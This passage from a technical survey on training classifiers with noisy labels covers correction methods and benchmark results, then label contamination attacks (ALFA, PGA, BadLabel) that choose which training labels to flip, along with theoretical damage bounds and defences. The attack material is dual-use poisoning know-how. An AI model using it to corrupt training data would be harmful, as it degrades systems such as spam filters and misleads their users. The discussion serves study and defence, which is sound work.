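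*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) offers a theory of why the effect of weighting fades, based on the margins that gradient descent favours. The theory also covers weights that the model learns during training. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weighting can still affect accuracy after a finite number of training steps, depending on how it changes the margin and how well it balances the two distributions. Both papers limit Byrd and Lipton's warning to long training without a penalty, but do not refute it.

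### Weights learned from trusted examples

If a small set of examples has trusted labels, the program can learn the weights instead of deriving them from flip rates. A 2018 method by Ren and colleagues treats the weight of each training example as a quantity to optimise:

1. Take a trial step on a batch of noisy examples, using the current weights.
2. Measure the resulting loss on the trusted examples.
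3. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss, then take the real step.

If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on noisy example i, g_clean is the average gradient on the trusted examples and α is the step size, a small trial step changes the trusted loss by about

−α · Σᵢ wᵢ · (gᵢ · g_clean)

An example gets more weight if it moves the network in the same direction as the trusted examples. An image of a fox labelled "cat" tends to move the network the other way, so it gets less. Meta-Weight-Net, from 2019, trains a small second network to calculate each example's weight from its loss, so the program doesn't have to find each weight separately.

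This approach doesn't require flip rates or assume class-conditional noise. But Liu and Tao's weights have a fixed target, the ratio of two posteriors, and the correct values recover the clean risk. Learned weights change throughout training, and their quality depends on the trusted set. If the trusted set contains no foxes, for example, it provides little information about which fox labels are right.

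A single weight can only strengthen or weaken the influence of an example's recorded label. *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* replaces the weight with a vector that has one entry between 0 and 1 for each class. A second network produces the vector from the image's features and its recorded label, and the method multiplies the classifier's scores by this vector during training. The vector is random, and a penalty keeps its distribution close to one that a third network predicts from the image alone. This penalty discourages the second network from relying on the recorded label when the label conflicts with the image. The method uses only the classifier at test time.

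With 1,000 trusted labels and 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels moved to one other class, a small residual network scored 70.8% without correction, 87.5% with Meta-Weight-Net and 91.2% with variational rectification. In a similar test with only 100 trusted labels, variational rectification reached 91.1%. It also raised a larger network's score from 42.3% to 68.2% on CIFAR-100 with 40% artificial instance-dependent noise. Versions of the method that selected confident examples from the noisy data instead of using trusted ones scored between 0.5 and 10 points lower on average.

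Even so, trusted labels don't guarantee the best result. In the same comparison, with 40% of CIFAR-100 labels moved to one other class, variational rectification reaches 67.8%, while early-learning regularisation, which uses no trusted labels for training, reaches 73.7%. Early-learning regularisation adds a loss term that keeps the network close to its own earlier predictions.

### Selecting examples with small losses

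If a network learns clean patterns first, its loss early in training should be lower on correct labels than on wrong ones. *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes this "small-loss hypothesis" as the basis of many methods. The simplest methods train only on the lowest-loss examples, much like the trimmed likelihood method of Awasthi and colleagues. Co-teaching trains two networks at once, and each selects small-loss examples for the other, so that neither simply reinforces its own mistakes.

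Discarding an example wastes its image, which may still be useful. DivideMix, from 2020, fits two overlapping distributions to the losses and uses them to estimate which labels are correct. It discards the suspicious labels but keeps their images for semi-supervised learning, in which the networks predict labels for these images and train on the predictions.

Selecting examples by loss has two weaknesses. A correctly labelled but unusual image can have a high loss, and once memorisation begins, wrong labels have low losses too. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both with IDO, a method that counts the epochs in which the network's prediction has disagreed with the recorded label. The count never falls, so it still includes early disagreements after the network memorises a wrong label. IDO uses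 the count to estimate how likely the label is to be correct and how difficult the image is, and combines three loss terms based on these estimates.

They compared this count with the loss on CIFAR-100 with 40% instance-dependent noise. Final accuracy was 78.2% when the program collected losses after one epoch, but only 68.8% when it collected them after eight. With the count, the corresponding accuracies were 82.7% and 81.5%.

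Another option is to replace a recorded label with a mixture of that label and the network's prediction, which *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls label refurbishment. Nguyen and colleagues warn that if wrong labels dominate or are easy to learn, the network's early predictions will be wrong, and training on them amplifies the error. Their CANOLA system therefore changes labels only after the training loss has stabilised.

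### Results on human labels

Artificial noise follows whatever rule the experimenter chooses. To test methods on real mistakes, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid crowd workers to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This produced CIFAR-10N, with labels from three workers per image, and CIFAR-100N, with one label per image. Individual workers mislabelled about 18% of the CIFAR-10 images, and a majority vote reduced this to 9%. On CIFAR-100, 40% of the new labels disagreed with the originals, but some of these labels were also valid, as when workers often chose "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish.

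Wei and colleagues then tested whether the errors were class-conditional. They divided the images of each CIFAR-10 class into five groups by appearance and compared the groups' flip rates. Under class-conditional noise, these rates would differ only by chance within a class. They rejected this hypothesis with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶.

The next table gives test accuracy in per cent for networks of the same type. The "worst" labels are wrong wherever at least one of the three workers made a mistake, so the noise rate is 40%. T-revision and volume minimisation estimate the transition matrix without clear anchor points. Co-teaching+ is a later version of co-teaching, and ELR+ is early-learning regularisation with two networks.

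| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10N, one worker | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 92.9 | 85.0 | 77.7 | 55.5 |
| Forward correction | 93.0 | 86.9 | 79.8 | 57.0 |
| T-revision | 93.4 | 88.3 | 80.5 | 51.6 |
| Volume minimisation | 92.1 | 88.3 | 80.5 | 57.8 |
| Co-teaching+ | 92.4 | 89.7 | 83.3 | 57.9 |
| ELR+ | 95.4 | 94.4 | 91.1 | 66.7 |
| DivideMix | 95.4 | 95.2 | 92.6 | 71.1 |

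The three methods that use a transition matrix gained at most 3.3 points on CIFAR-10N, while DivideMix gained 10 to 15. Part of DivideMix's lead is unrelated to noise, because it also uses two networks and stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), and it beats ordinary training even on clean labels. But it also loses less accuracy to noise, dropping 2.8 points between the clean and worst labels, compared with 15.2 for no correction and 13.2 for forward correction.

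The failure of the class-conditional assumption explains less of this than one might expect. Wei and colleagues also generated artificial class-conditional labels with the same average transition matrix as the human ones. On the artificial version of the worst labels, the uncorrected network scored 86.7% and forward correction 86.9%. Forward correction gained almost nothing even though its assumption held, probably because the correct label was still the most common one in most classes, which left little to correct.

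The networks did memorise wrong human labels more readily than artificial ones, which Wei and colleagues attribute to workers making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images. This lowered the uncorrected network's accuracy by 9 points on the worst labels, but DivideMix's by only 0.3.

Later methods have nearly closed the gap on CIFAR-10N. ProMix ranks first in the archived ranking in Papers With Code 2's *Image Classification on CIFAR-10N-Worst*, with 96.2% accuracy. CIFAR-100N is still harder. With a pretrained residual network, IDO reached 73.6% there, compared with 72.9% for DivideMix and 56.8% for the uncorrected network.

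### Have pretrained models made corrections unnecessary?

Pretraining reduces the damage from wrong labels, but corrections still help. In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) first trained networks on the images alone, teaching them to recognise altered copies of the same picture. They then trained the networks on the noisy labels without any correction. Pretraining raised accuracy from 72.7% to 78.7% on the worst CIFAR-10N labels and from 43.9% to 47.6% on CIFAR-100N.

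The gains were much larger with heavy artificial noise. At 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 27.3% to 57.2%, whereas starting from ImageNet weights gave only 33.7%. All these networks were trained on labels for just ten epochs, so their absolute accuracy was low and they had little time to memorise. In a 100-epoch test, the pretrained networks still overfitted, but more slowly.

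Restricting which parts of the network are trained also helps. Szczecina and colleagues took DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on a large external collection, and trained only a linear classifier on its features to recognise land types in satellite images. With 40% symmetric noise, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 92.6%, compared with a fall from 96.8% to 92.9% when they trained the whole model. They describe the labelled training images as the test set, so the absolute figures may be too high.

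Zhang and colleagues' IDO experiments on CIFAR-100 give the most direct evidence on whether corrections still matter. All the networks in the next table are pretrained. ViT-B/16 is larger than ResNet-50, and SCE adds a noise-tolerant term to the cross-entropy loss. "Similar class" noise moves labels only between classes that look alike.

| Model and method | 20% symmetric | 60% symmetric | 40% similar class | 40% instance-dependent |
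|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no correction | 75.5 | 41.1 | 53.4 | 58.8 |
| ResNet-50, IDO | 85.1 | 81.4 | 78.2 | 83.8 |
| ViT-B/16, SCE | 91.3 | 87.4 | 73.4 | 83.6 |
| ViT-B/16, early-learning regularisation | 91.5 | 89.7 | 84.6 | 91.4 |
| ViT-B/16, IDO | 92.7 | 91.5 | 89.7 | 92.3 |

The pretrained ResNet-50 does badly without a correction. With the larger ViT-B/16, the three methods' results are within 1.4 points of each other at 20% symmetric noise, but they span 16 points when labels move between similar classes. Good features make random label errors easy to ignore, but they don't determine which of two similar classes is the correct label. The comparison doesn't include ViT-B/16 without a correction, so we can't tell how much any of the three methods improves it.

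A pretrained model can also classify images without any training labels, which avoids label noise in the task's own training set. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this with CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. CLIP was moderately accurate on every dataset, but tuning its text prompts on noisy labels with a robust method made it more accurate. Tuning the prompts on CLIP's own predictions helped only slightly, so the noisy labels contained useful information that CLIP lacked.

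## Attacks that choose which labels to flip

Most of the corrections so far assume that labels are flipped at random, but in a label contamination attack, an attacker chooses which ones to flip. Spam filters are an obvious target, since anyone with an account can report legitimate mail as spam. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) gives another example. Researchers train detectors on data collected from websites that hire workers for spam campaigns, so the people who run those sites can corrupt the data.

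### What the attacker knows, can change and wants

Studies of these attacks usually assume that the attacker knows a lot. In the worst case, the attacker has the whole training set with its clean labels and knows which learning algorithm the victim will use. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker still has the training set but doesn't know the victim's model.

The attacker can flip at most B labels and can't change the inputs. Some labels may be harder to change than others, so a more general version assigns each flip a difficulty and limits the total. The experiments below treat all flips as equally difficult.

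Attackers also differ in their aims. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to lower the classifier's overall accuracy, for example to make a spam filter so unreliable that people turn it off. In an integrity attack, the attacker tries to change particular predictions, for example to get one spammer's messages through, and may leave other predictions unchanged.

### A two-level problem

Let zᵢ = 1 if the attacker flips the label of example i, and 0 otherwise. An availability attack then solves

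**maximise R(f_z) over z, with Σ zᵢ ≤ B**

where R is the risk on clean labels and f_z is the classifier that the victim learns from the altered labels:

f_z = the f that minimises Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ)) + penalty(f)

The attacker flips labels before the learner trains, so the effect of the flips depends on the classifier the learner then produces. To evaluate a set of flips exactly, the attacker has to train a classifier on the altered data. The flips also interact, because each one moves the decision boundary and changes which flip would be best next. Choosing them one at a time against the original classifier therefore doesn't work well.

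Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried to find the best 20 labels to flip among 300 examples by checking every combination. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and they stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. At a millisecond per combination, checking them all would have taken about 10²⁰ years. Finding the best set of flips is NP-hard, so a fast exact method probably doesn't exist.

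Practical attacks look for a good set of flips rather than the best one. They often let each zᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns a search over combinations into a smooth optimisation problem, and then round the resulting values to 0 or 1.

### Attacks on support vector machines

*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert a support vector machine, and proposed correcting its kernel as a defence. The paper's heuristic attack favours flipping the labels of examples that the original classifier gets right with confidence, and coordinates the flips in the two classes so that the boundary tilts.

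Xiao, Xiao and Eckert replaced this with an optimisation method called ALFA (Adversarial Label Flip Attack). ALFA looks for a set of labels that the original classifier would fit badly but a new classifier could fit well. It alternates between retraining the classifier and revising the flips. It took about three seconds for 300 examples.

They compared ALFA with random flips and two simple rules: flip the labels of the examples nearest to the boundary, or of those furthest from it. The table gives the test error in per cent after each strategy flipped 20 of 100 labels in artificial two-dimensional data.

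| True boundary and classifier | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, linear | 1.8 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 21.8 |
| Straight, kernel | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 26.5 | 32.4 |
| Curved, linear | 23.5 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 40.5 | 48.0 |
| Curved, kernel | 5.1 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 40.8 |

The same number of wrong labels can raise the error slightly or substantially, depending on which labels are flipped. In the first row, random flips raise the error by 0.1 points, while ALFA raises it by 20 points.

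They also measured the percentage of labels each strategy had to flip before the classifier did no better than guessing (50% error). The next table shows the averages over ten real datasets with 200 training examples each.

| Classifier | Random | Nearest | Furthest | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 41.6 | 70.8 | 27.5 | 27.3 |
| Kernel | 26.9 | 62.9 | 17.2 | 11.0 |

Against linear classifiers, ALFA is no better on average than flipping the labels of the examples furthest from the decision boundary, which requires only the original classifier's scores. ALFA outperforms this simpler attack against kernel classifiers, which can bend their boundary around a few well-placed flips.

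Some of the kernel results exaggerate the danger. On the covtype dataset, ALFA had to flip only 2.2% of the labels, but random flipping also required only 6.6%, so the classifier was probably already weak before the attack. The experiments used the same penalty setting for every dataset. Small training sets also reduce the share of labels the attack has to flip. For kernel classifiers, ALFA's average share rises from 8.0% with 100 examples to 12.6% with 300.

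Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later tuned the classifiers by cross-validation and used 500 training examples from each of five datasets. With 20% of labels flipped, ALFA and three other optimised attacks pushed the error close to 50%, while random flips and the two simple rules barely reached 30%. Their strongest attack builds up groups of flips that do more damage together, but takes much longer to compute.

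They also question earlier advice to use kernels with bounded values, which limit how far an extreme input can move the classifier. That limit helps against an attacker who can change inputs, but a flexible kernel may make things worse if the attacker can only flip labels.

### Attacking a model the attacker can't see

*Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* (Zhao, An and colleagues, 2017) considers an attacker who may have any aim and need not know the victim's model. A target weight vector w* represents the aim. For an integrity attack, w* comes from training a classifier on the chosen inputs with the labels the attacker wants them to get. For an availability attack, it comes from training on the whole dataset with every label reversed. The attacker then looks for label flips that turn the victim's weights towards w*, and measures success by the cosine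 of the angle between the two vectors.

The projected gradient ascent (PGA) attack starts with a random set of fractional flips. At each step it estimates how a small change in each flip would affect the angle, adjusts the flips within the budget and retrains the classifier.

The only test of integrity attacks used 100 artificial points, where flipping 20 labels brought five kinds of classifier close to an arbitrary target. The experiments on real data cover only availability attacks and use five datasets: Australian (690 examples), W8a (10,000), Spambase (4,601), Wine (130) and Skin (5,000). They compare PGA with ALFA and with the best of 50 random sets of flips. PGA's results are also the best of 50 runs.

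PGA did significantly more damage to a support vector machine than either baseline. On W8a, flipping 30% of the labels cut accuracy from 90% to 30%, which is worse than guessing. Under ALFA, accuracy tends to stop falling near 50%, whereas PGA is designed to reverse the classifier's predictions completely.

These accuracies are for the training set, not for new examples. The difference is probably small for a linear classifier with 300 features and 10,000 examples, but it matters a great deal for other models.

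Attackers who can't see a model can compute the flips against a substitute and hope that they also work on the victim model. Zhao and colleagues computed attacks on five substitutes with a 30% budget and tried each on eight victims. The table shows the victims' accuracy, in per cent, averaged over the three datasets they report (Australian, Spambase and Skin). Rows are substitutes and columns are victims. SVM is a linear support vector machine, LS-SVM is a version with a squared loss, and "polynomial" and "RBF" are kernel versions.

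| | SVM | Logistic | LS-SVM | Polynomial | RBF | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SVM** | 47 | 54 | 49 | 61 | 54 | 69 | 70 | 43 |
| **Logistic** | 55 | 53 | 51 | 61 | 65 | 69 | 70 | 41 |
| **LS-SVM** | 51 | 52 | 42 | 59 | 59 | 67 | 69 | 38 |
| **Polynomial** | 77 | 67 | 66 | 60 | 68 | 67 | 72 | 50 |
| **RBF** | 86 | 83 | 80 | 81 | 49 | 70 | 70 | 61 |

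Attacks computed on linear models transfer much better, doing about as much damage to the polynomial classifier as the attack designed for it. Attacks computed on the RBF classifier hardly transfer. On Skin, one cut the RBF classifier's accuracy to 38% but left the linear support vector machine at 94%, probably because those flips rely on small bends in the decision boundary that a linear model can't make.

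Nearly every entry in the columns for decision trees and nearest neighbours is close to 70%, whichever attack produced it, but these figures aren't evidence that the attacks transfer. A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses a single neighbour, the usual default in the software used, returns the recorded label of each training example. With 30% of labels flipped, it agrees with the clean labels 70% of the time, and random flips would give the same figure. A fully grown decision tree does nearly the same. Measuring how much these attacks harm the two models would require a test on fresh examples.

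The table also has no accuracies without an attack, so it ranks the attacks but doesn't give the size of each loss.

In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues announce a defence algorithm that identifies the examples an attacker most likely changed, but in the paper they only discuss two directions for a defence. One is to look for suspicious examples near known flips and at the extremes of the data, because the flips in their artificial example formed clusters and were mostly extreme points. The other is to model the contest between attacker and learner as a game.

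### How much accuracy a budget can cost

There is a simple bound on the damage to a learner that minimizes training error. Suppose the attacker flips a fraction ε of the labels. Let R(f) be the share of training examples that a classifier f gets wrong under the clean labels, and R′(f) the share it gets wrong under the altered labels. Only the flipped examples can make R(f) and R′(f) differ, so they differ by at most ε for every classifier.

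Let f* be the best classifier in the family on the clean labels and f′ the best on the altered ones. Then

**R(f′) ≤ R′(f′) + ε ≤ R′(f*) + ε ≤ R(f*) + 2ε**

The middle step holds because f′ makes the fewest mistakes on the altered labels. The attack therefore lowers accuracy on the training examples by at most 2ε. For new examples, the bound also includes the usual sampling error, which shrinks as the training set grows.

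An attacker can reach this limit. Suppose identical copies of one email make up 2ε of the training set, and the attacker flips the labels of half of them. The two labels are now equally common, so the learner has no basis for choosing between them, and the wrong choice adds 2ε to its error rate. The limit of 2η that Blanc and colleagues cite for nasty noise therefore also applies, in the worst case, to attackers who can flip labels but not change inputs.

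With 30% of the labels flipped, 2ε is 60 points, which equals the drop in accuracy on W8a from 90% to 30%. The original classifier matched 90% of the clean labels, so it still matches at least 60% of the altered ones. The damaged classifier matches at most 60%, the 30% it gets right plus the 30% that the attacker flipped. So even a learner that minimized the exact number of training mistakes could have barely any reason to choose the original. But a drop in training accuracy from 90% to 60% is easy to notice for anyone who knows what accuracy to expect.

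The kernel attacks of Xiao, Biggio and colleagues also come close to the limit of 2ε. In one artificial example, flipping 10% of the labels raised the test error from 2.5% to 21.75%, an increase of 19.25 points against a limit of 20.

However, the limit doesn't protect learners that minimise a surrogate loss. In the earlier one-feature example, a single bad example at y·x = −20 was enough to make logistic regression misclassify ten good ones. An attacker can create that bad example by flipping the label of one at y·x = 20. Any positive weight classifies all eleven examples correctly under their true labels, but after this one flip (9% of the labels), logistic regression gets all eleven wrong. A learner that minimised the number of mistakes would have kept a positive weight, which contradicts one training label instead of ten. The example also helps to explain why flips far from the boundary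 work so well against linear models.

### The Kearns and Li bound

At low noise rates, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee under malicious noise is about half that under nasty noise, because chance decides which examples the adversary controls. Kearns and Li prove that no learner can guarantee an error below ε unless the share of corrupted examples, η, satisfies

**η < ε / (1 + ε)**

Here ε is the learner's target error, not the share of bad data. To guarantee 90% accuracy (ε = 0.1), the learner needs η to be below about 9.1%. Solving for ε gives ε > η/(1 − η), the form of the limit given in the first section.

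The proof uses two rules that disagree on only two inputs, u and w. Rule 1 labels u positive and w negative, and rule 2 labels u negative and w positive. Suppose rule 1 is correct and u makes up a fraction ε of the true positives. The adversary replaces each positive example it controls with w, labeled positive. Then u makes up a fraction (1 − η)ε of the observed positives, and w makes up a fraction η.

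If rule 2 is correct, the adversary does the same with u and w swapped. The two shares are equal when η = (1 − η)ε, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε). At that rate, the observed positives look the same under both rules, and a corresponding trick makes the negatives look the same too. The learner has to guess, however much data or computing time it has, and a wrong guess gives an error of at least ε.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues attribute the bound η/(1 − η) to random label noise, but it applies only when an adversary chooses what the corrupted examples contain. Symmetric random flips at a rate below 1/2 do not impose this limit.

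The bound also assumes that the learner's final rule is deterministic. According to *Sample Efficient Strategies for Learning in the Presence of Noise* (1999), if the rule can make random predictions, the limit rises to 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or 16.7% for a target error of 10%. In the example, a rule that picks either label with equal probability on the disputed inputs is wrong about them only half the time.

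In the other direction, Kearns and Li show that if η is under ε/4, a learner with enough data can guarantee an error below ε by picking a rule that disagrees with nearly as few labels as possible. As with the 2ε argument, finding such a rule can take far too long.

Blanc and colleagues identify a class of efficient algorithms for which letting an adversary choose which examples to corrupt lowers the tolerable noise rate by at most about a factor of two. These algorithms ignore contradictions, meaning that their output doesn't change when the same input is added twice, once with each label. If one of them tolerates malicious noise at rate η, it can be turned into an efficient learner that tolerates nasty noise at rate cη, for any constant c below 1/2. A linear classifier that uses only the direction of the average of y·x, as with the unhinged loss, ignores contradictions because the two copies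 cancel.

### Recent measurements

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports much smaller losses than the earlier studies. With 20% of the MNIST labels flipped, logistic regression lost 7 points of accuracy on clean test data, a linear support vector machine lost less, and a random forest (a vote of many decision trees) lost under one point. The 2ε limit would allow a loss of 40 points. These losses are closer to what random flips caused in the earlier experiments than to what optimised attacks caused, so they provide little evidence of how a random forest would perform under flips chosen to reduce its accuracy.

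An attack on a single class can also leave overall accuracy unchanged. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), an attacker relabelled trucks as cars in the training data for an acoustic vehicle classifier. Flipping 48 labels, or 0.5% of the total, raised the share of trucks classified as cars from about 0% to 95.7%, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

Trucks made up only about 3% of the training examples, so misclassifying every truck could lower overall accuracy by at most about 3 points. The paper treats a change of that size as smaller than the variation between training runs. An operator who monitored only overall accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

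The size of the effect is still surprising, because the 48 flips affected only roughly one truck in six. At ε = 0.5%, the 2ε limit is one percentage point of overall accuracy, equal to about a third of the trucks. Either the classifier was already misclassifying many trucks as something other than cars, which would explain why its accuracy didn't fall, or its training procedure was far more sensitive to a few wrong labels than a learner that minimises mistakes would be.

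## Methods for random noise against chosen flips

A careless annotator and an attacker can both mislabel 10% of the positives. The corrections for class-conditional noise use only the flip rate, so they treat the two cases alike. But the attacker selects which examples to corrupt, and this selection causes most of the corrections' problems. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, treats it as a crucial difference between poisoning and noise.

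### Three assumptions that fail

Under class-conditional noise, the probability that a label is flipped depends only on the example's true class. An attacker selects examples by their inputs, so the flip rate may be 1 in one region of the input space and 0 everywhere else, in which case the average rate is wrong for every input.

The corrections also assume that the flip rates are stable and sum to less than 1. An attacker who can flip 10% of the labels can push the flip rate above 1/2 in a chosen region while the average stays low. Attackers compute their flips against a particular learner, so the pattern may change if the defender switches to another learning algorithm. Cross-validation doesn't expose the problem, because the held-out labels contain the same pattern of flips.

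Estimates of the flip rates rely on anchor points. Liu and Tao estimate ρ₊₁ as the lowest value of P(Ŷ=−1|x). Under attack, that minimum comes from positives that the attacker left alone, so the estimate is close to zero. The same problem arises with many classes. The input with the highest noisy posterior for "deer" is either an untouched deer or, for example, a truck in a region where every truck is now labeled "deer". Either input makes "deer" labels look always right, and if this happens for every class, forward correction becomes ordinary training.

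### A region that reweighting can't repair

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives that don't overlap, so every clean label is certain. Then 100 of the positives get a negative label, and all the negatives keep theirs.

If the flips are random, the noisy posterior P(Ŷ=+1|x) is 0.9 at every positive and 0 at every negative. The minima give ρ₊₁ = 0.1 and ρ₋₁ = 0, which are correct, and the importance weights are

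- 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.9) = 1.11 for a positive label;
- (0.1 − 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1) = 0 for a negative label on a true positive;
- (1 − 0.1) / (0.9 × 1) = 1 for a negative label on a true negative.

The 900 remaining positives count as 1,000, and the flipped examples disappear.

Now suppose an attacker uses the same 100 flips on a region that contains exactly 100 positives. The noisy posterior is 0 in that region, 1 at the other positives and 0 at the negatives. Both minima are 0, so both estimated flip rates are 0, every weight is 1, and reweighting reduces to ordinary training. A flexible classifier predicts negative throughout the region and gets 10% of the positives wrong.

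Knowing the true average flip rate wouldn't help. With ρ₊₁ = 0.1, the formula gives each flipped label a weight of (1 − 0.1) / (0.9 × 1) = 1, the same as a true negative. The corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues also treats these labels as true negatives.

The attacker can nearly double the damage by flipping just over half the labels in a larger region. The results in the table hold for a flexible classifier trained on plenty of data with Liu and Tao's weights and estimated noise rates.

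| Where the 10% of flips go | Noisy posterior there | Estimated ρ₊₁ | Weight of a flipped label | Positives misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random positives | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
| All of one region | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 51% of a larger region | 0.49 | 0 | 1 | 19.6% |

In the first row, a flexible classifier would make no mistakes even without weights, because 0.9 is above 0.5. In the last row, supplying the true average rate would lower the threshold on the noisy posterior from 0.5 to 0.45. The attacker would then have to flip 55% of the labels in the region, but could still cover about 18% of the positives.

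By flipping 51% of the labels in the region, the attacker changes 5% of all labels and causes errors on 9.8% of all examples, just under the 2ε limit for learners that minimise mistakes. Diochnos describes an attack on rules for bit strings that also comes close to this limit.

No method that uses only the inputs and the observed labels can repair the filled region in general, because the same training set would arise if the region were truly negative and every label were correct. The learner needs something else, such as trusted labels or a good reason to believe that the true boundary is simple.

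### A kernel correction derived from random flips

The kernel correction of Biggio and colleagues is an early attempt to use a random-noise model against an attacker. A support vector machine gives each training example a multiplier λᵢ between 0 and a constant C. Training chooses the multipliers that minimise

½ Σᵢⱼ λᵢλⱼ·yᵢyⱼ·K(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ λᵢ

subject to Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ = 0, where the kernel K measures the similarity of two inputs.

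The correction replaces each product yᵢyⱼ by its expected value when every label flips independently with probability μ. For two different examples, this multiplies the product by (1 − 2μ)². For an example paired with itself, the product is always 1. The double sum therefore becomes

**(1 − 2μ)²·Σᵢⱼ λᵢλⱼ·yᵢyⱼ·K(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 − (1 − 2μ)²]·Σᵢ λᵢ²·K(xᵢ, xᵢ)**

At μ = 0.1, the two factors are 0.64 and 0.36. The second sum penalises large multipliers, so the classifier relies a little on many examples rather than heavily on a few. This could plausibly also help against chosen flips, although the derivation doesn't cover them.

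In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) compared the correction with their own defence. They set its assumed noise level to the true share of flipped labels, which a real defender wouldn't know. One dataset had 2,000 artificial points with two features, and the attack flipped labels far from the boundary of a linear classifier. The table gives the final percentage accuracy on clean test labels for one setting of the kernel and penalty.

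| Labels flipped | None | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 96.8 | 95.7 | 90.0 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 71.7 |
| With the kernel correction | 94.0 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 75.8 | 69.3 |

The correction helped only at 15% flips, where it raised the score by 0.6 points. With no flips, it lowered the score by nearly three points. The correction changes nothing at μ = 0, so Bal and colleagues probably assumed some noise even when there were no flips.

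They also classified film reviews from IMDB as favourable or unfavourable, after flipping the labels that most influenced the language model RoBERTa. The corrected classifier matched the ordinary one on clean labels and was 0.1 to 0.7 points worse at every level of poisoning. Both still scored above 85% with 40% of labels flipped. Both classifiers used features from a fine-tuned RoBERTa as inputs. If that fine-tuning used clean labels, the features already separated the two classes well, which would help explain why the flips did so little harm.

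### Noise-tolerant networks under attack

*BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives the broadest comparison, testing 11 methods for noisy labels on flips chosen to damage ordinary training. The attack trains a network on the clean data for 120 epochs and adds up how badly each alternative label fits each image. It then assigns the worst-fitting labels, up to a fixed share of the dataset. The flipped images tend to lie far from the class boundaries and form clusters, much like the filled region in the worked example.

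The next table gives each method's test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, at its best epoch. T-revision trains with importance weights, so it is the closest test of Liu and Tao's approach in a deep network. SOP learns a separate noise term for each example, which is similar to Tibshirani and Manning's shifts.

| Method | 40% symmetric | 20% chosen | 40% chosen | 60% chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
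| Ordinary training | 79.9 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 39.6 |
| T-revision | 86.8 | 77.0 | 57.2 | 36.0 |
| Co-teaching | 84.8 | 80.4 | 56.8 | 14.4 |
| DivideMix | 95.1 | 84.8 | 58.4 | 28.4 |
| Early-learning regularisation | 91.3 | 85.7 | 62.6 | 35.2 |
| ProMix | 97.0 | 95.0 | 48.4 | 24.9 |
| SOP | 95.6 | 85.0 | 66.3 | 42.6 |

T-revision gained seven points over ordinary training under symmetric noise and almost nothing under chosen flips, as the worked example predicts. Under chosen flips, ordinary training's accuracy was close to the share of correct labels: 77% when 80% of labels were correct, 59% when 60% were, and 40% when 40% were. We would expect this if the network learned the flips as a rule and applied it to new images. Under symmetric noise, the network can't predict which images have wrong labels, and its accuracy is much higher than the share of correct labels.

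*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that co-teaching and DivideMix, which select examples by their loss, depend on wrong labels being harder to fit than correct ones. With 40% of labels flipped by BadLabel, the wrong labels had lower losses than the correct ones after five epochs. Selecting examples with small losses then favours the attacker's labels, which probably explains why both methods did worse than ordinary training when 60% of the labels were wrong.

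The results at 20% are more encouraging. Every method in the table except T-revision beat ordinary training by at least three points, and ProMix scored only about two points lower than under 20% symmetric noise. Few attackers control even a fifth of the labels, so this column is more relevant than the others. On CIFAR-100, one method, RoG, also did well at 40%. It fits a robust statistical model to the network's features, and it scored 58.6% under chosen flips and 60.8% under symmetric noise, while ordinary training ended at 34.9% under chosen flips.

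However, BadLabel optimises its flips against ordinary training, not against these methods. An attacker who knew the defender was using ProMix might do more damage while still flipping 20% of the labels.

### Massart noise, between random and chosen

Under Massart noise, an adversary sets a flip rate η(x) between zero and a cap η for each input, and the label then flips at random with that probability. If the cap is below 1/2, the adversary can make wrong labels more common in some regions than in others, but correct labels remain more likely everywhere. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) places this model between symmetric noise and the agnostic model, where an adversary can flip any small fraction of the labels.

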